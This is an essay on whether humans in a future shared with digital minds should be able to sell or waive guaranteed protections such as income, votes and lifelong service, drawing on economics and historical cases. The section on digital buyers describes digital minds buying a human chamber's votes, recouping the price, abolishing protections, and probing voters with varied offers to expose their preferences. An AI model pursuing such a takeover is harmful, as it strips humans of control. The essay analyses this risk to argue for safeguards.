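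The objection rests on relational egalitarianism, the ideal that people should relate to one another as equals. In Lippert-Rasmussen's version, citizens should treat each other as equals who hold views about what they should all do. Buyer treats Seller's view as an obstacle he can pay to get past, and together they deprive Upright's view of its equal influence. The objection does not depend on the rich dominating the poor, since Buyer could be the poorest of the three and Upright could have had the same chance to buy Seller's vote.

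He can also explain why some trades seem harmless. If one camper cares about dinner and another about who collects the firewood, they may swap votes, because each vote still expresses somebody's opinion on the matter. He would let shareholders sell their votes too, since a company is not supposed to give its members an equal say.

Lippert-Rasmussen admits that his argument will not persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with Buyer's payment. Another difficulty is that people vote against their own opinions to please a friend or a spouse, and few of us would make that illegal. He answers that such votes are harder to police and less likely to change an election, but those are practical differences rather than differences of principle.

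Lippert-Rasmussen considers the objection that Upright would have no complaint if everyone had freely agreed in advance to allow vote buying. He finds it powerful but replies that the agreement would have authority only if nobody had bought the votes that produced it. He is also attracted to the idea that people could withdraw their consent to a vote market at any time, as they can with consent to sex. That would make a permanent sale hard to justify.

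The vote sale is worse in one respect than the camping case, where the seller knew which decision he was selling. The woman gives up her vote on laws that nobody has proposed yet, including laws about people not yet born, so her vote can never again express her opinion on anything.

### Digital buyers and human sellers

Digital minds would be unusually good at buying votes. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise they would hold 99.99% of all resources, so the $2.5 billion needed to win over four billion voters might be trivial to them. Copies of one mind could agree on a strategy immediately and negotiate with every human in a single afternoon. The human sellers would be strangers to one another, and each might get a worse price because her AI bargained less well than the buyer's.

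Buying control of the chamber could pay for itself. Suppose the buyers spend $40 million on a majority and the chamber then votes to transfer $40 million of human funds to them. They have recovered the price, partly from the people who refused to sell, and they still hold the votes. They could then reduce the guaranteed income or abolish the chamber, and every vote would be formally lawful.

The secret ballot would not protect against the vote sale, because the buyers hold the ballot itself. In an ordinary election, someone paid to vote a certain way can take the money and vote as she pleases, because the buyer cannot check. Trade in transferable ballots could also weaken secrecy. Jeffers reports Nicolas Maloberti's argument that people reveal something about their political preferences by how they respond to offers, which could expose them to intimidation. A digital mind that made every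 voter a series of slightly different offers could learn a great deal from the refusals.

The case against the vote sale is therefore much stronger than the case against the income sale. It would remain strong even if every seller were well informed and received the best possible price, because the people who did not sell have the main complaint. It also applies to gifts. If 500,001 people gave their votes to digital minds out of sympathy, the other 500,000 would lose control of the chamber just as they would after a sale. Making votes only market-inalienable would still allow such gifts, so votes should be fully inalienable.

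The same reasoning applies to other rights whose purpose is to give a group control over something. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humanity might control 10% of all accessible resources. Suppose a trust managed this share and gave every adult one vote and a yearly dividend. A member who sold his dividend would become poorer without reducing the other members' control, but selling his vote would help an outsider take charge of what belongs to them all. The trust could let members sell some or all of their dividends but not transfer their votes.

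Companies sometimes let shareholders sell their votes, but the human trust differs from a company in two ways. A shareholder who dislikes the new management can sell her shares and invest elsewhere, while a member of the trust has nowhere else to take her share of humanity's resources. The trust is also supposed to give every human an equal say, so Lippert-Rasmussen's reason for tolerating vote selling in companies does not apply to it.

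Forbidding the sale would not stop people from relying on digital minds for political advice. The woman could ask one how to vote before every election and follow its advice. If most of her neighbours did the same, digital minds might have nearly as much influence over the chamber as if they had bought it. Freiman would point out that persuasion is legal and can harm other people too. But a digital mind that only advises her has to convince her again at each election, and if the chamber began to strip humans of their protections, she and her neighbours could still vote against it.

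## How one person's waiver can weaken the floor for others

A vote sale harms people who refuse to sell because officials count everyone's votes together. The other three trades affect other people less directly. If a woman sells her guaranteed income or promises a digital mind lifelong service, her neighbour keeps his own income and can still refuse to serve anyone. But if many people make such bargains, employers and lenders may offer him worse terms, he may have to keep explaining why he hasn't signed, and too few people may still have a reason to defend the floor.

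### Worse terms for people who refuse

The economist Basu (2003), in *The Economics and Law of Sexual Harassment in the Workplace*, asks whether a government should ban sexual harassment at a firm widely known for it. People who take a job there know what to expect, so they and the firm both seem to gain. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, gives a more explicit example, in which a firm announces on a sign outside its personnel office that it offers excellent pay and generous health benefits but reserves the right to harass its staff.

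Basu thinks an informed adult may take a risk for extra money, but he defends a ban to protect the workers who will not sign. He argues that one such contract may harm nobody else, while a large number of them make life worse for those workers. If many firms offered these jobs, the terms of ordinary jobs might deteriorate.

Suppose 1,000 workers each earn $50,000 a year in jobs where harassment is forbidden. Exposure to harassment would be as bad as losing $1,000 a year for 600 of them and $20,000 a year for the other 400. The law then lets workers waive the protection. Once waivers are common, jobs that require a waiver pay $53,000 and protected jobs pay $45,000.

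| What the job is worth to the worker | Tolerant worker | Averse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Protected job before waivers | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Protected job once waivers are common | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Waiver job once waivers are common | $52,000 | $33,000 |

The tolerant workers sign and gain $2,000 each. The averse workers refuse and lose $5,000 each, though they have agreed to nothing.

With slightly different numbers, the signers lose as well. If waiver jobs paid only $49,000, they would be worth $48,000 to a tolerant worker. She would still sign, because a protected job now pays $45,000, but she was better off when nobody could sign. Basu shows that in a case like this a ban leaves every worker better off. He also shows why exceptions are dangerous. When a ban is in place, letting one tolerant worker sign helps her and seems to hurt nobody, so a court that considered each request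 separately would grant hers and, for the same reason, the next 599.

Basu takes from Derek Parfit the idea that individually harmless contracts can add up to a harm, and gives two formal versions of it. In one, there are infinitely many workers, so a single signature changes nothing. In the other, the number is finite but people cannot perceive very small differences, just as a coffee drinker notices an extra spoonful of sugar but not an extra grain. A simpler reading is that each contract does a little harm. If pay in protected jobs falls evenly as people sign, each of the 600 signatures lowers it by about $8, too little for anyone to sue over.

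The weakest step is the assumption that pay in protected jobs falls. Basu claims only to have shown that such a result is logically possible, and says that showing more would require a realistic model of the labour market. Pay could even rise if tolerant workers leave for waiver jobs faster than firms convert their posts, because the remaining employers would be short of applicants. Pay falls if firms convert their posts faster than workers move, because averse workers then compete for fewer protected jobs.

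The argument also requires people to differ in how much they value the protection. If everybody minded equally, nobody would pay for having an unusually strong aversion. In *Workplace Hostility*, Collis and Van Effenterre (2025) found evidence of such differences in a choice experiment with 2,048 recent graduates and alumni of a large public university. Participants were willing to give up between 12% and 36% of their wage to avoid hostile workplaces, or $6,000 to $18,000 on a salary of $50,000. Women were more averse than men to workplaces with sexual harassment, so a market in waivers would probably cost women more.

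### When bondage drives out a better option

In Basu's first case, the people who sign benefit. *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (Genicot, 2001) describes a market in which people who freely choose bondage would be better off if the law forbade it.

Poor farm workers have often bound themselves to a landlord in return for a loan. Opponents of bans argue that these workers must have had no better option, and cite reports that many freed labourers went back to their masters when governments did not enforce a ban strictly. Genicot replies that these opponents treat the workers' other options as fixed, when the availability of bondage may itself keep those options poor.

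The workers in her model earn wages only at harvest time and have no savings, so they need credit to get through the lean season. A local lender can enforce repayment only by refusing future loans. A landlord can enforce it directly, because he feeds a bonded worker all year and keeps the harvest. The lender's risk is that a worker can always default and go to the landlord.

Suppose a worker's well-being is 4 a year without credit, 6 in bondage and 9 with a loan that she repays. Defaulting brings her a one-time gain of 10. She values the present more than the future, so all later years together are worth two and a half present years to her.

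If bondage is illegal, defaulting reduces her well-being from 9 to 4 in every later year. She values this loss at 2.5 × 5 = 12.5, which is more than 10, so she repays and the lender is willing to lend. If bondage is legal, she can still get 6 after defaulting, so her loss from defaulting is only 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. The lender expects her to default and refuses to lend. She then chooses bondage because 6 is better than 4, although a ban would have given her 9. In Genicot's model, the landlord makes his terms just generous enough that lenders refuse to lend.

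Genicot's result that a ban can help workers depends on lenders who compete with one another, or at least limit the interest they charge, and on a landlord with some monopoly power. If no lender appears after the ban, the worker falls from 6 to 4. The economist T. N. Srinivasan had earlier found that a ban would harm bonded workers, but his model assumed that the landlord would refuse anyone who had defaulted on another lender.

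A digital mind that could monitor a debtor constantly would enforce debts more effectively than a landlord could. If people could always enter its service after defaulting, ordinary lenders might stop offering unsecured loans. But people with a guaranteed income could already buy food through the lean season, so Genicot's argument would apply mainly to larger loans, such as those for education or a business.

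### Having to explain a refusal

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1982 essay that more choice is not always better than less. Choosing takes time and can cause anxiety. Having a choice also makes people responsible for outcomes they could previously blame on luck, and others may then press them to choose responsibly. For example, once doctors can test a pregnancy for a genetic disease, relatives may ask the parents of a child with the disease why they did not have the test.

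Velleman argues that a patient with the option of euthanasia may have to justify staying alive. His argument goes further because it applies even to someone who always chooses well. He compares an unwanted option to a colleague's dinner invitation, after which you can no longer stay at home without declining. In another of his examples, a night cashier is safer if she cannot open the shop's safe, because a robber gains nothing by threatening her.

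Suppose a woman has a guaranteed income and her brother needs $200,000 to save his restaurant. If nobody can sell such an income, he has no reason to mention hers. Once people are allowed to, she must either sell it or refuse him help she could have given. Even if she is right to refuse, she may wish she had never had the choice.

Refusing to waive a protection can hurt someone even when nobody tries to talk her out of refusing. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 pay reliably and 100 do not. If he cannot tell them apart, he sees a 10% risk in each. The law then lets applicants pledge their guaranteed income against unpaid rent, and 850 of the reliable ones do so. Of the 150 who refuse, 100 are unreliable. If the landlord doesn't ask why they refused, he now sees a two-thirds risk in each of them, including a reliable applicant who refused on principle.

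People can pressure her in this way only if they can find out whether she has waived her protection and have some hold over her, such as her affection or her need for a home. Confidentiality would help only if she could not prove what she had done, because if she could show the landlord a certificate, he could demand one.

Nearly every new freedom lets others ask people why they don't use it. Once the law allows divorce, a friend can ask an unhappily married man why he stays, but few people would ban divorce to spare him the question. Being able to leave a bad marriage matters far more than avoiding an occasional awkward conversation. An option to give up the floor is harder to defend, because everyone would have to justify keeping their own share, while the main benefit would go to people who wanted something the floor did not already provide. But those people may want it badly, so the burden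 of explaining a refusal is a reason against allowing waivers but does not prove that they should be illegal.

### Losing the people who keep the floor enforced

Laws that protect people last longer when many people will vote for them, pay for them and go to court over them. Someone who has sold her own protection has less reason to do any of this.

Suppose 1,000 people hold a protection, and the whole floor fails if fewer than 600 still hold it. A buyer offers each person 5 units for a waiver. People who accept still rely on the rest of the floor. If it fails, all 1,000 lose 100 units each, so each person's result depends on what the other 999 do.

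| How many of the others waive | She keeps the protection | She waives it |
|---|---|---|
| 399 or fewer | 0 | +5 |
| Exactly 400 | 0 | −95 |
| 401 or more | −100 | −95 |

Waiving leaves her 5 better off unless exactly 400 others waive, in which case her waiver brings the floor down. Keeping the protection is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds 5%. If the others decide independently and are all equally likely to waive, the chance is never more than about 2.6%. She therefore waives, and so does everyone else who reasons as she does. If they all waive, each receives 5 and loses 100, so the buyer has paid 5,000 in total and caused losses of 100,000.

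The calculation resembles the one for selling votes, but a floor can fail this way without an election. Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, analyses the general problem using the example of a monopolist who offers customers a small discount if they promise never to buy from a competitor. A competitor needs a minimum number of customers to survive, so if enough people sign, none enters the market and everybody keeps paying the monopoly price, less the small discount.

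Neeman points out that such games have another stable outcome. In the floor game, exactly 400 people would waive, and each of the remaining 600 would refuse because she knew that her waiver would destroy the floor. Nobody would be worse off than before, but each of the 600 must be sure that the other 599 will refuse. Neeman then adds uncertainty by assuming that a few people always refuse to sign, a few always sign, and the rest calculate. As the group grows, the chance that any one signature is decisive shrinks towards zero. In a large enough group, even a tiny payment persuades everyone who calculates, so the floor survives only if enough people refuse whatever the price.

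The outcome is the same if the floor weakens gradually. Suppose each waiver weakens enforcement slightly, so that all 1,000 people lose 0.1. A person who signs gains 5 and loses 0.1, while the others together lose 99.9. She has even less reason to refuse than in the case of a sudden collapse, because her signature alone never makes the floor collapse.

Defenders of the floor could outbid the buyer. Paying 600 people slightly more than 5 each to keep their protection would cost just over 3,000 and prevent a loss of 100,000. But if the money came from donations, each person would prefer to let others give, so a tax would probably have to fund the payments. Neeman finds that counteroffers reduce the damage without eliminating it, partly because a firm competing with the buyer bids only what its own profits justify and ignores what its customers would gain.

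How realistic the threshold is depends on how a society enforces the floor. Treaty bots of the kind Bostrom and Shulman describe might protect the last holder as well as the first thousand, and a constitution that is very hard to amend would need less everyday support. People who have signed waivers may also keep voting for the floor for their children's sake. The danger is greater if the legislature decides each year how much to spend on the floor.

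### When harm to others justifies a ban

Almost every bargain affects somebody outside it. A family that moves to a town pushes up rents a little, and a new bakery takes customers from an old one. Neeman and Freiman both recognise that if harm to outsiders were enough to justify a ban, the law would have to forbid many things that nobody wants to forbid.

Economists often discount harms that work through prices, because one person's loss is another's gain. When rents rise, landlords receive what tenants lose. The same is partly true of the harassment example. The averse workers lose $2 million in total and the tolerant workers gain $1.2 million, so workers as a group lose $800,000. The firms save $200,000, because their wage bill falls from $50 million to $49.8 million. If the freedom to harass staff is also worth more than $600,000 to the firms, total gains exceed total losses.

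Most people would find that a strange reason to allow it. That reason is especially unsuitable for the floor, which is meant to protect humans even when super-beneficiaries would gain more.

The case for a ban is clear when a practice leaves everyone the ban is meant to help worse off, including the people who sign a waiver. This happens in the threshold game and when waiver jobs pay $49,000. Someone who wanted to sign would still have a reason to vote for the ban, because she would be better off if it bound everyone.

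When signers gain and refusers lose, the law has to choose between them. Basu accepts that this choice requires a further moral principle. He suggests elsewhere that nobody should have to pay for having certain preferences. A man who wants to sleep through half the week should accept that he will earn less, but a woman should not have to take a pay cut because she does not want her boss to harass her.

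This principle suits the floor well, because a society that guarantees something to every human has already decided that people should not have to buy it. Higher rents are not normally a reason to forbid a sale, since nobody is guaranteed a cheap flat. But they become a reason if people living on the guaranteed income can no longer afford a home.

A defender of trade could answer that the floor guarantees the protection, not the salary that used to come with it. The averse worker still has a job without harassment, and $45,000 is enough to live on. This reply is fair when the pay cut is small, but much less convincing if refusing costs her half her income, because then only people with money to spare can afford a protection that was supposed to be universal.

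Basu also rejects the simpler argument that courts should not enforce contracts between very unequal parties. If courts refused to enforce contracts between rich and poor, he argues, the rich would stop dealing with the poor, who could then not even get a loan. A court that cancelled every contract between a human and a far richer digital mind would likewise shut humans out of much of the economy. A better test is how a particular kind of contract affects other people.

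Even when waivers do harm the people who refuse, a remedy less drastic than a ban might be enough. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 workers are tolerant and 200 are averse, with the same pay as before. The signers gain $1.6 million in total and the refusers lose $1 million. A levy of $1,250 on each waiver job would raise the $1 million needed to pay each refuser $5,000. The refusers would then be no worse off than before, and the signers would still be $750 better off each.

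Compensation of this kind requires officials to know what protected jobs would have paid if nobody had signed. It also works only for losses that money can replace, and it is hard to put a price on having to justify keeping one's own food and heating. If the floor collapses, there may also be no institution left to make the payments.

A cap on the number of waivers deals better with the threshold. If the law allowed only 300, the people who used them would gain 1,500 in total, and 700 people would still hold the floor protection. A complete ban would lose those gains without making the floor any safer. But nobody is likely to know the threshold exactly. Raising the cap from 300 to 400 would add 500 to the gains and put 100,000 at risk. The increase is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of collapse by less than half a percentage point.

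A cap can even relieve some of the pressure on people who refuse. Once all the waivers are taken, the woman can tell her brother she can't sell, just as she could under a ban. But a cap is hard to keep in place, because everyone on the waiting list can argue that one more waiver would make no difference, and each will be nearly right. A ban is easier to defend against such requests, so it has the advantage where collapse would be permanent and the threshold is uncertain.

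### Which trades affect other people

The service contract is the trade most likely to worsen the terms offered to others. An employer may value a worker who cannot leave, and if many people accept lifelong contracts, jobs with a right to leave could become scarcer or pay less. Genicot's argument about lenders also applies here. So does the pressure of having to explain a refusal, since an employer can ask every applicant why she wants to keep the right to resign. Losing people who would defend the floor matters less, because a court can release one unwilling servant whether or not many others demand their release.

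The income sale doesn't directly reduce the monthly payment of the woman's neighbour, but it does expose the neighbour to requests from relatives and landlords to sell hers too. The fund that bought the woman's income may lobby to keep the payments going. But voters may be less willing to pay taxes for a guaranteed income once much of the money goes to rich digital minds, and people who have sold theirs no longer have a stake in defending it. A cap on sales would reduce this danger, and a rule that the woman must keep enough to live on would both reduce it and protect her.

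In the vote sale, the threshold is a majority of the chamber, so the danger does not depend on guesses about how political support works. A cap well below half the seats would leave humans with a majority, but the buyers could still decide every close vote. A captured chamber could also repeal any compensation.

The upload bargain could affect others in all three ways once it became common. Suppose a hospital for biological patients costs $10 million a year to keep open and serves 10,000 people, or $1,000 each. If 8,000 of them upload, the cost rises to $5,000 for each of the remaining 2,000. Taxpayers may begin to ask why an old woman who remains a patient does not upload too, and her children may wonder the same. She would also have fewer allies if the legislature proposed closing the hospital, because most of its original patients would no longer need it.

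## What happened when protections were made tradeable

The arguments about refusers, lenders and thresholds rest mostly on models with invented numbers. But governments have often let people sell or waive valuable protections, and five of these cases are fairly well documented. They concern land, shares in state industry, limits on working hours, criminal trials and the protection of life.

### Native American land after 1887

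Native tribes in the United States held about 138 million acres in 1887. That year Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which let the president divide reservations into private plots, with 160 acres for each head of household. To protect the new owners, the government held each plot in trust for twenty-five years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it.

By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native holdings had fallen to 48 million acres, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Wilson, in *Indian Land Problems*, counted 52.1 million. Most of the loss was land that no individual ever owned, so letting poor people sell their land does not explain most of it. The government declared the land left over after allotment "surplus" and took it or opened it to settlers. The acreages below come mainly from nativeland.info's *The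 General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, an advocacy project's account that draws on Wilson's figures.

| How the land left Native hands | Acres |
|---|---|
| Tribes ceded surplus land | 38 million |
| Settlers took surplus land inside reservations | 22 million |
| Heirs sold inherited plots under government supervision, 1903–1934 | 2.4 million |
| Owners sold other plots under government supervision, 1908–1934 | 1.3 million |
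| Owners sold land after receiving full title, or lost it through debt, unpaid tax and other causes | about 26 million |

The last row is the remainder of the 90 million acres lost, and it would be about 22 million on Wilson's count. These totals do not separate land that people chose to sell from land that lenders and counties took. Of the 52.1 million acres that were not lost, 34.3 million belonged to tribes as a whole, so no individual could sell a plot of it.

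Congress relaxed the ban on selling the land in stages. From 1902, heirs could sell inherited plots. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged "competent" by issuing a fee patent, which gave the owner full title. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, and the state could tax it. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, reports that the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, issued more than 32,000 fee patents covering 4.2 million acres between 1906 and 1920.

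In 1907 and 1908 the agency approved nearly every application for a patent. In 1908 it found that 60% of the people who had received one had lost their land. Since most of these owners had asked for the power to sell, this figure is the closest thing in the record to a measure of that power's effect. But some applications were fraudulent. Two officials at the Otoe Agency worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply, vouched for their competence and charged them for the service.

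About 10,000 of the patents went to people who had not agreed to them. From 1917 the agency issued patents automatically to anyone with half or less Indian ancestry. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in a 1928 statement, "I took the patent but I didn't want to take it." She now owed tax and had no money to pay it, so she sold the land. Others mortgaged their plots to pay the tax, fell behind on the loan and lost the land.

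Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe refused their patents and would not pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that full title had never passed to them because they had not applied for it and had refused it. The Indian Office then made it hard for other owners to use this ruling by demanding proof that they had protested. Charles Burke, who ran the agency, wrote that an owner who accepted a patent and mortgaged or sold the land had "waived any rights that he otherwise might have had". Yet an official had told one man that the county would sell his land for unpaid tax whether he took the patent or not. Hattie Clifford signed for hers because her neighbours said that people who did not sign would lose their land. Some owners were away fighting in the First World War when their patents arrived.

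This history is weak evidence about free sales by well-informed people, because fraud, illegal taxes and official pressure explain so much of it. Its narrower relevance to the human floor is that the power to sell also exposed owners to creditors and tax collectors, so people who never wanted to sell lost their land too. Similarly, if people may sell a guaranteed income, a lender may demand it as security. The agency also treated silence as consent, which supports the worry that the holder of an alienable protection may have to prove that she never gave it up.

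### What the bar on sale cost

When allotment ended in 1934, the remaining trust plots stayed in trust indefinitely, often beside plots with full title. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) measured the long-run cost of forbidding sale by comparing neighbouring plots of the two kinds in satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012.

Officials may have given full title to the owners of better land, or to better farmers, which would make the comparison misleading. Dippel and colleagues therefore compared plots only within areas about two miles square, where the visible differences in land quality disappeared. They also used the original owner's year of birth, because younger children received their plots later. Those plots were more likely to still be in trust when the policy stopped, for reasons unrelated to farming skill.

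Plots with full title were used more intensively, by about half a standard deviation. Dippel and colleagues roughly estimate that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a plot of 160 acres. One reason is that a bank won't lend against land it cannot seize. Another is that after several generations of inheritance, a single plot can have so many owners that it becomes hard for them to agree on any use of it.

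These figures compare plots rather than families. If an owner sold her land cheaply in 1910 and a stranger's grandchildren now run a hotel on it, the hotel counts in favour of full title, even if her descendants have nothing. The study is therefore a much better measure of what a ban on sale costs the economy than of what it costs the people it protects.

The ban also did not keep the land in Native use, because owners who cannot sell can still lease. In a 2017 farm census of 75 reservations cited by nativeland.info, Native Americans received only about 13% of the farm revenue. Owners also depended on the government to collect their rents. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a landowner from the Blackfeet Reservation, sued the government on behalf of about 500,000 people whose money it had mismanaged, and the government eventually settled for more than $3 billion.

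Land that tribes own collectively began at a level of use closer to that of the trust plots, but from 1974 it pulled ahead of them in development as fast as plots with full title did. Dippel and colleagues think either full title or a return to tribal ownership would be better than leaving plots in trust, and that each tribe should choose. If nobody can sell a share, someone seems to need the authority to put it to use.

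### Shares that Alaska Natives could not sell

In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Each person enrolled in a region received up to 100 shares in that region's corporation and could not sell them for twenty years.

As the twenty-year bar on selling shares neared its end, a Senate committee worried that many shareholders still had too little business experience to sell on the open market without Alaska Natives losing control of the corporations. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that amendments passed in 1988 extended the bar until each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The report also describes the corporations as still exempt from federal securities law, an exemption a corporation would lose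 if its shareholders voted to allow sales.

One objection to the extension, preserved in the Reagan Library, was that the government had promised shareholders the right to sell at fair value from 1991 and was now taking that right away. The amended law, which the government archive govinfo reproduces, gives partial relief. In some cases, a shareholder who votes to lift the bar on sales and loses can demand that the corporation pay her for her shares.

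In 2010 the twelve regional corporations in Alaska took in almost $8.2 billion and earned about $368 million in profit, or roughly $3,300 for each of their 111,000 shareholders. One corporation, in the oil-producing north, earned almost 45% of that profit. The bar on sale is only one possible reason for the sharp contrast with allotment. The corporations also share revenue from timber, oil and minerals, and several depend heavily on a federal programme that helps them win government contracts.

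The bar on selling shares also did not prevent bad management. At least two of the twelve corporations went bankrupt in their early decades. A thirteenth, for Alaska Natives living elsewhere, received money but no land and has been largely insolvent since 2007, after a downturn in its markets and a lawsuit involving its former chief executive. Its shares lost nearly all their value even though no shareholder had sold any. A trust for humanity's 10% of resources could likewise fail because of incompetent trustees, even if no member could sell a vote.

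### Russian privatisation vouchers

The Russian government gave its citizens a freely tradeable stake from the start. In October 1992 it began issuing vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles, and more than 140 million people collected one. Each voucher represented an equal claim on state industry, and Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that each would be worth two cars. Until the middle of 1994, holders could exchange their vouchers for company shares, deposit them in an investment fund or sell them for cash.

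By most estimates, about a quarter of the vouchers were sold for cash and a somewhat larger share went to the funds. The exact figures are unknown because a voucher belonged to whoever held it and no register recorded the sales. The price fell to around 4,000 roubles within months and later recovered, but high inflation makes rouble prices misleading. In dollars, it moved mostly between about $5 and $20. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who helped design the programme, calculated that at auction prices all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American company.

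A few years later a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's oil and metal production. The rules had let the managers and workers of most companies buy a controlling stake before outsiders could bid. The most notorious transfers came in 1995 and 1996, after the vouchers had expired, when the government auctioned stakes in some of the largest companies to well-connected banks. People often blame the businessmen's control instead on poor families selling their vouchers for a few bottles of vodka.

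Keeping the voucher did not guarantee a better result, either. Someone who exchanged it for shares in the gas company Gazprom might have done very well, while many of the funds paid almost nothing. In the Czech programme of the same period, citizens could not legally sell their vouchers, but the ban did not protect people who had to hand control to somebody else. In the first round, citizens placed about 70% of their investment points with funds, and some fund managers then stripped out the assets.

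Russia's privatization vouchers resemble the quadrillionth of the universe that Bostrom and Shulman propose for each person, since both give people a claim on an asset they can't value. Pensioners in 1993 could not tell whether $10 was a good price for a voucher, and often neither could the buyer, but a digital mind buying someone's share of the universe might know what it was worth. However, pensioners often sold because they needed food, which a working income floor would provide.

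### Minimum wages and maximum hours

American courts do not let workers waive the minimum wage, and the Supreme Court's reasons resemble several of the later arguments about the human floor. In *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a bank had not paid a night watchman for overtime. About two years after he left, it offered him the missing pay if he released it from all other claims under the Fair Labor Standards Act. He signed, took the money, and then sued for the extra damages that the Act awards to underpaid workers.

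The Court held that the watchman's release did not bind him. Congress had passed the Act because workers bargained from a weaker position, and a worker could not sign away a right that also served the public. The Court added that no employer should gain an advantage over competitors because its workers were more willing to give up their claims. This second reason is about protecting other firms and their staff, so it would apply even to a watchman who understood exactly what he was signing.

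*Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985) applied the rule to people who sincerely did not want to be paid. The foundation, a religious charity in Arkansas, ran petrol stations, clothing shops and other businesses. Its workers, many of them former addicts or offenders, received food, clothing and shelter but no wages. Several testified that they were volunteers and found payment offensive. The Court ruled unanimously that the Act protected them anyway. If workers could opt out by testifying that they were willing, employers could pressure them to say so, and competing businesses would have to cut wages. The Court noted that the workers could still give their wages back to the foundation. Ruth could likewise give back each month's energy after it arrived.

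These cases contain reasons and predictions, but no measurements of what would have happened if waivers had been legal. Banning waivers also doesn't guarantee that people receive the protection. When Annette Bernhardt and colleagues surveyed 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York in 2008, 26% had received less than the minimum wage in the previous week.

Britain has tested the opposite rule. Since 1998 the law has limited the working week to an average of 48 hours, but a worker may opt out in writing. She can cancel the opt-out with seven days' notice, or up to three months' notice if she agreed to a longer period, and her employer may not punish her for refusing to opt out or for cancelling.

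By the early 2000s about a third of British workers had signed the opt-out, according to an employers' survey cited by the European Commission, although only about 16% said they worked more than 48 hours. Many people had therefore waived a protection they did not need to waive. The legal scholars Catherine Barnard, Simon Deakin and Richard Hobbs found that many employers gave new recruits the opt-out form along with the contract. A recruit in that position may well sign, since she does not yet have the job and cannot easily prove why she lost it if she refuses. Trade unions also reported that a substantial minority of signers felt they had no choice.

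But Barnard and colleagues also found that many people who worked long hours wanted the overtime pay. Long hours became somewhat less common in Britain after 1998, even with the opt-out, though changes in the kinds of work people do may explain that. The waiver therefore became routine without the collapse that the threshold model predicts. Unlike someone who has sold a plot of land, a worker who signed without thinking can take the protection back within months.

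The service contract would remove that power. A digital employer could also easily satisfy the formal rules on consent by giving every applicant the same form and never mentioning what happens to those who leave it blank.

### The right to a criminal trial

The United States Constitution guarantees a jury trial to people accused of serious crimes, but most defendants give it up by pleading guilty, often in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Courts were long suspicious of such bargains. In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted that a guilty plea could be voluntary even if the defendant entered it to avoid a possible death sentence.

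Guilty pleas now account for about 97% of federal convictions, according to the US Sentencing Commission. In state courts, they accounted for 94% of felony convictions in 2006, the last year covered by a national survey. Trials were never the usual outcome, but they used to be much more common. The federal judge Jed Rakoff has pointed out that 19% of federal defendants went to trial in 1980 and fewer than 3% in 2010.

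Waiving a trial was legal at both dates, so legality alone cannot explain the fall in trials. A likelier explanation is that refusing a plea deal became riskier. Starting in the 1980s, Congress made long sentences mandatory for many crimes, so prosecutors could threaten harsher punishment and offer larger reductions. Heavier caseloads and stronger evidence may also have contributed.

*Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) shows how large the penalty for insisting on a trial can be. Paul Hayes faced a charge of passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison if he pleaded guilty, and threatened to charge him as a habitual offender if he did not. Hayes refused, a jury convicted him and he received a life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four, reasoning that the prosecutor had good grounds for the heavier charge and that Hayes had been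 free to accept or reject the offer.

Under Wertheimer's test, whether this was coercion depends on the sentence Hayes should have faced if he refused. If life imprisonment was just, the prosecutor was offering him leniency, but if five years was just, he faced decades in prison for using a constitutional right.

Researchers disagree about the average size of the penalty for going to trial. Federal defendants who lose at trial receive sentences about three times as long as those who plead guilty, but they may also have committed worse crimes. After adjusting for such differences, the legal scholar Andrew Kim estimated in 2015 that a trial made the sentence 64% longer. David Abrams, an economist and legal scholar, found in 2011 that defendants in Chicago's courts who went to trial could expect less prison time on average than those who pleaded guilty, once he counted the defendants whom trials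 set free. Even if he is right, a frightened defendant may reasonably prefer a certain two-year sentence to a one-in-ten chance of a fifteen-year sentence.

The same fear can lead innocent people to confess. In a small experiment in 2013, Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins accused students of cheating on a test and offered them a mild penalty if they confessed. Of those who had not cheated, 56% confessed. The students had far less at stake than a defendant does, so the figure is a weak guide to how often innocent people plead guilty, but it shows that a signed admission can be poor evidence.

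Plea bargaining also affects people who want a trial. Governments fund courts on the assumption that nearly everyone will plead guilty, so a defendant who insists on a trial may have to wait longer for it, perhaps in jail, even though the legal right to a trial is unchanged. Guaranteed human protections could be weakened in the same way, without being repealed, if digital minds controlled both the reward for waiving a protection and the penalty for keeping it.

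### Assisted dying as a possible counterexample

Where assisted dying is legal, a patient who chooses it irreversibly waives their most basic protection, the protection of their life. If permitting waivers always weakened protections, assisted dying should be a clear example.

Use of assisted dying varies widely. Canada recorded 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about 5.1% of all deaths, up from about 1,000 in 2016, when the practice became legal nationwide. The Netherlands recorded 9,958 in 2024, or 5.8% of deaths. Oregon, where only terminally ill patients qualify and they must take the prescribed lethal drugs themselves, reported 376 that year, a little under 1%. More people may have learned of an option they wanted, so an increase does not show that the protection has weakened. Canada also widened its law in 2021 to include people whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable.

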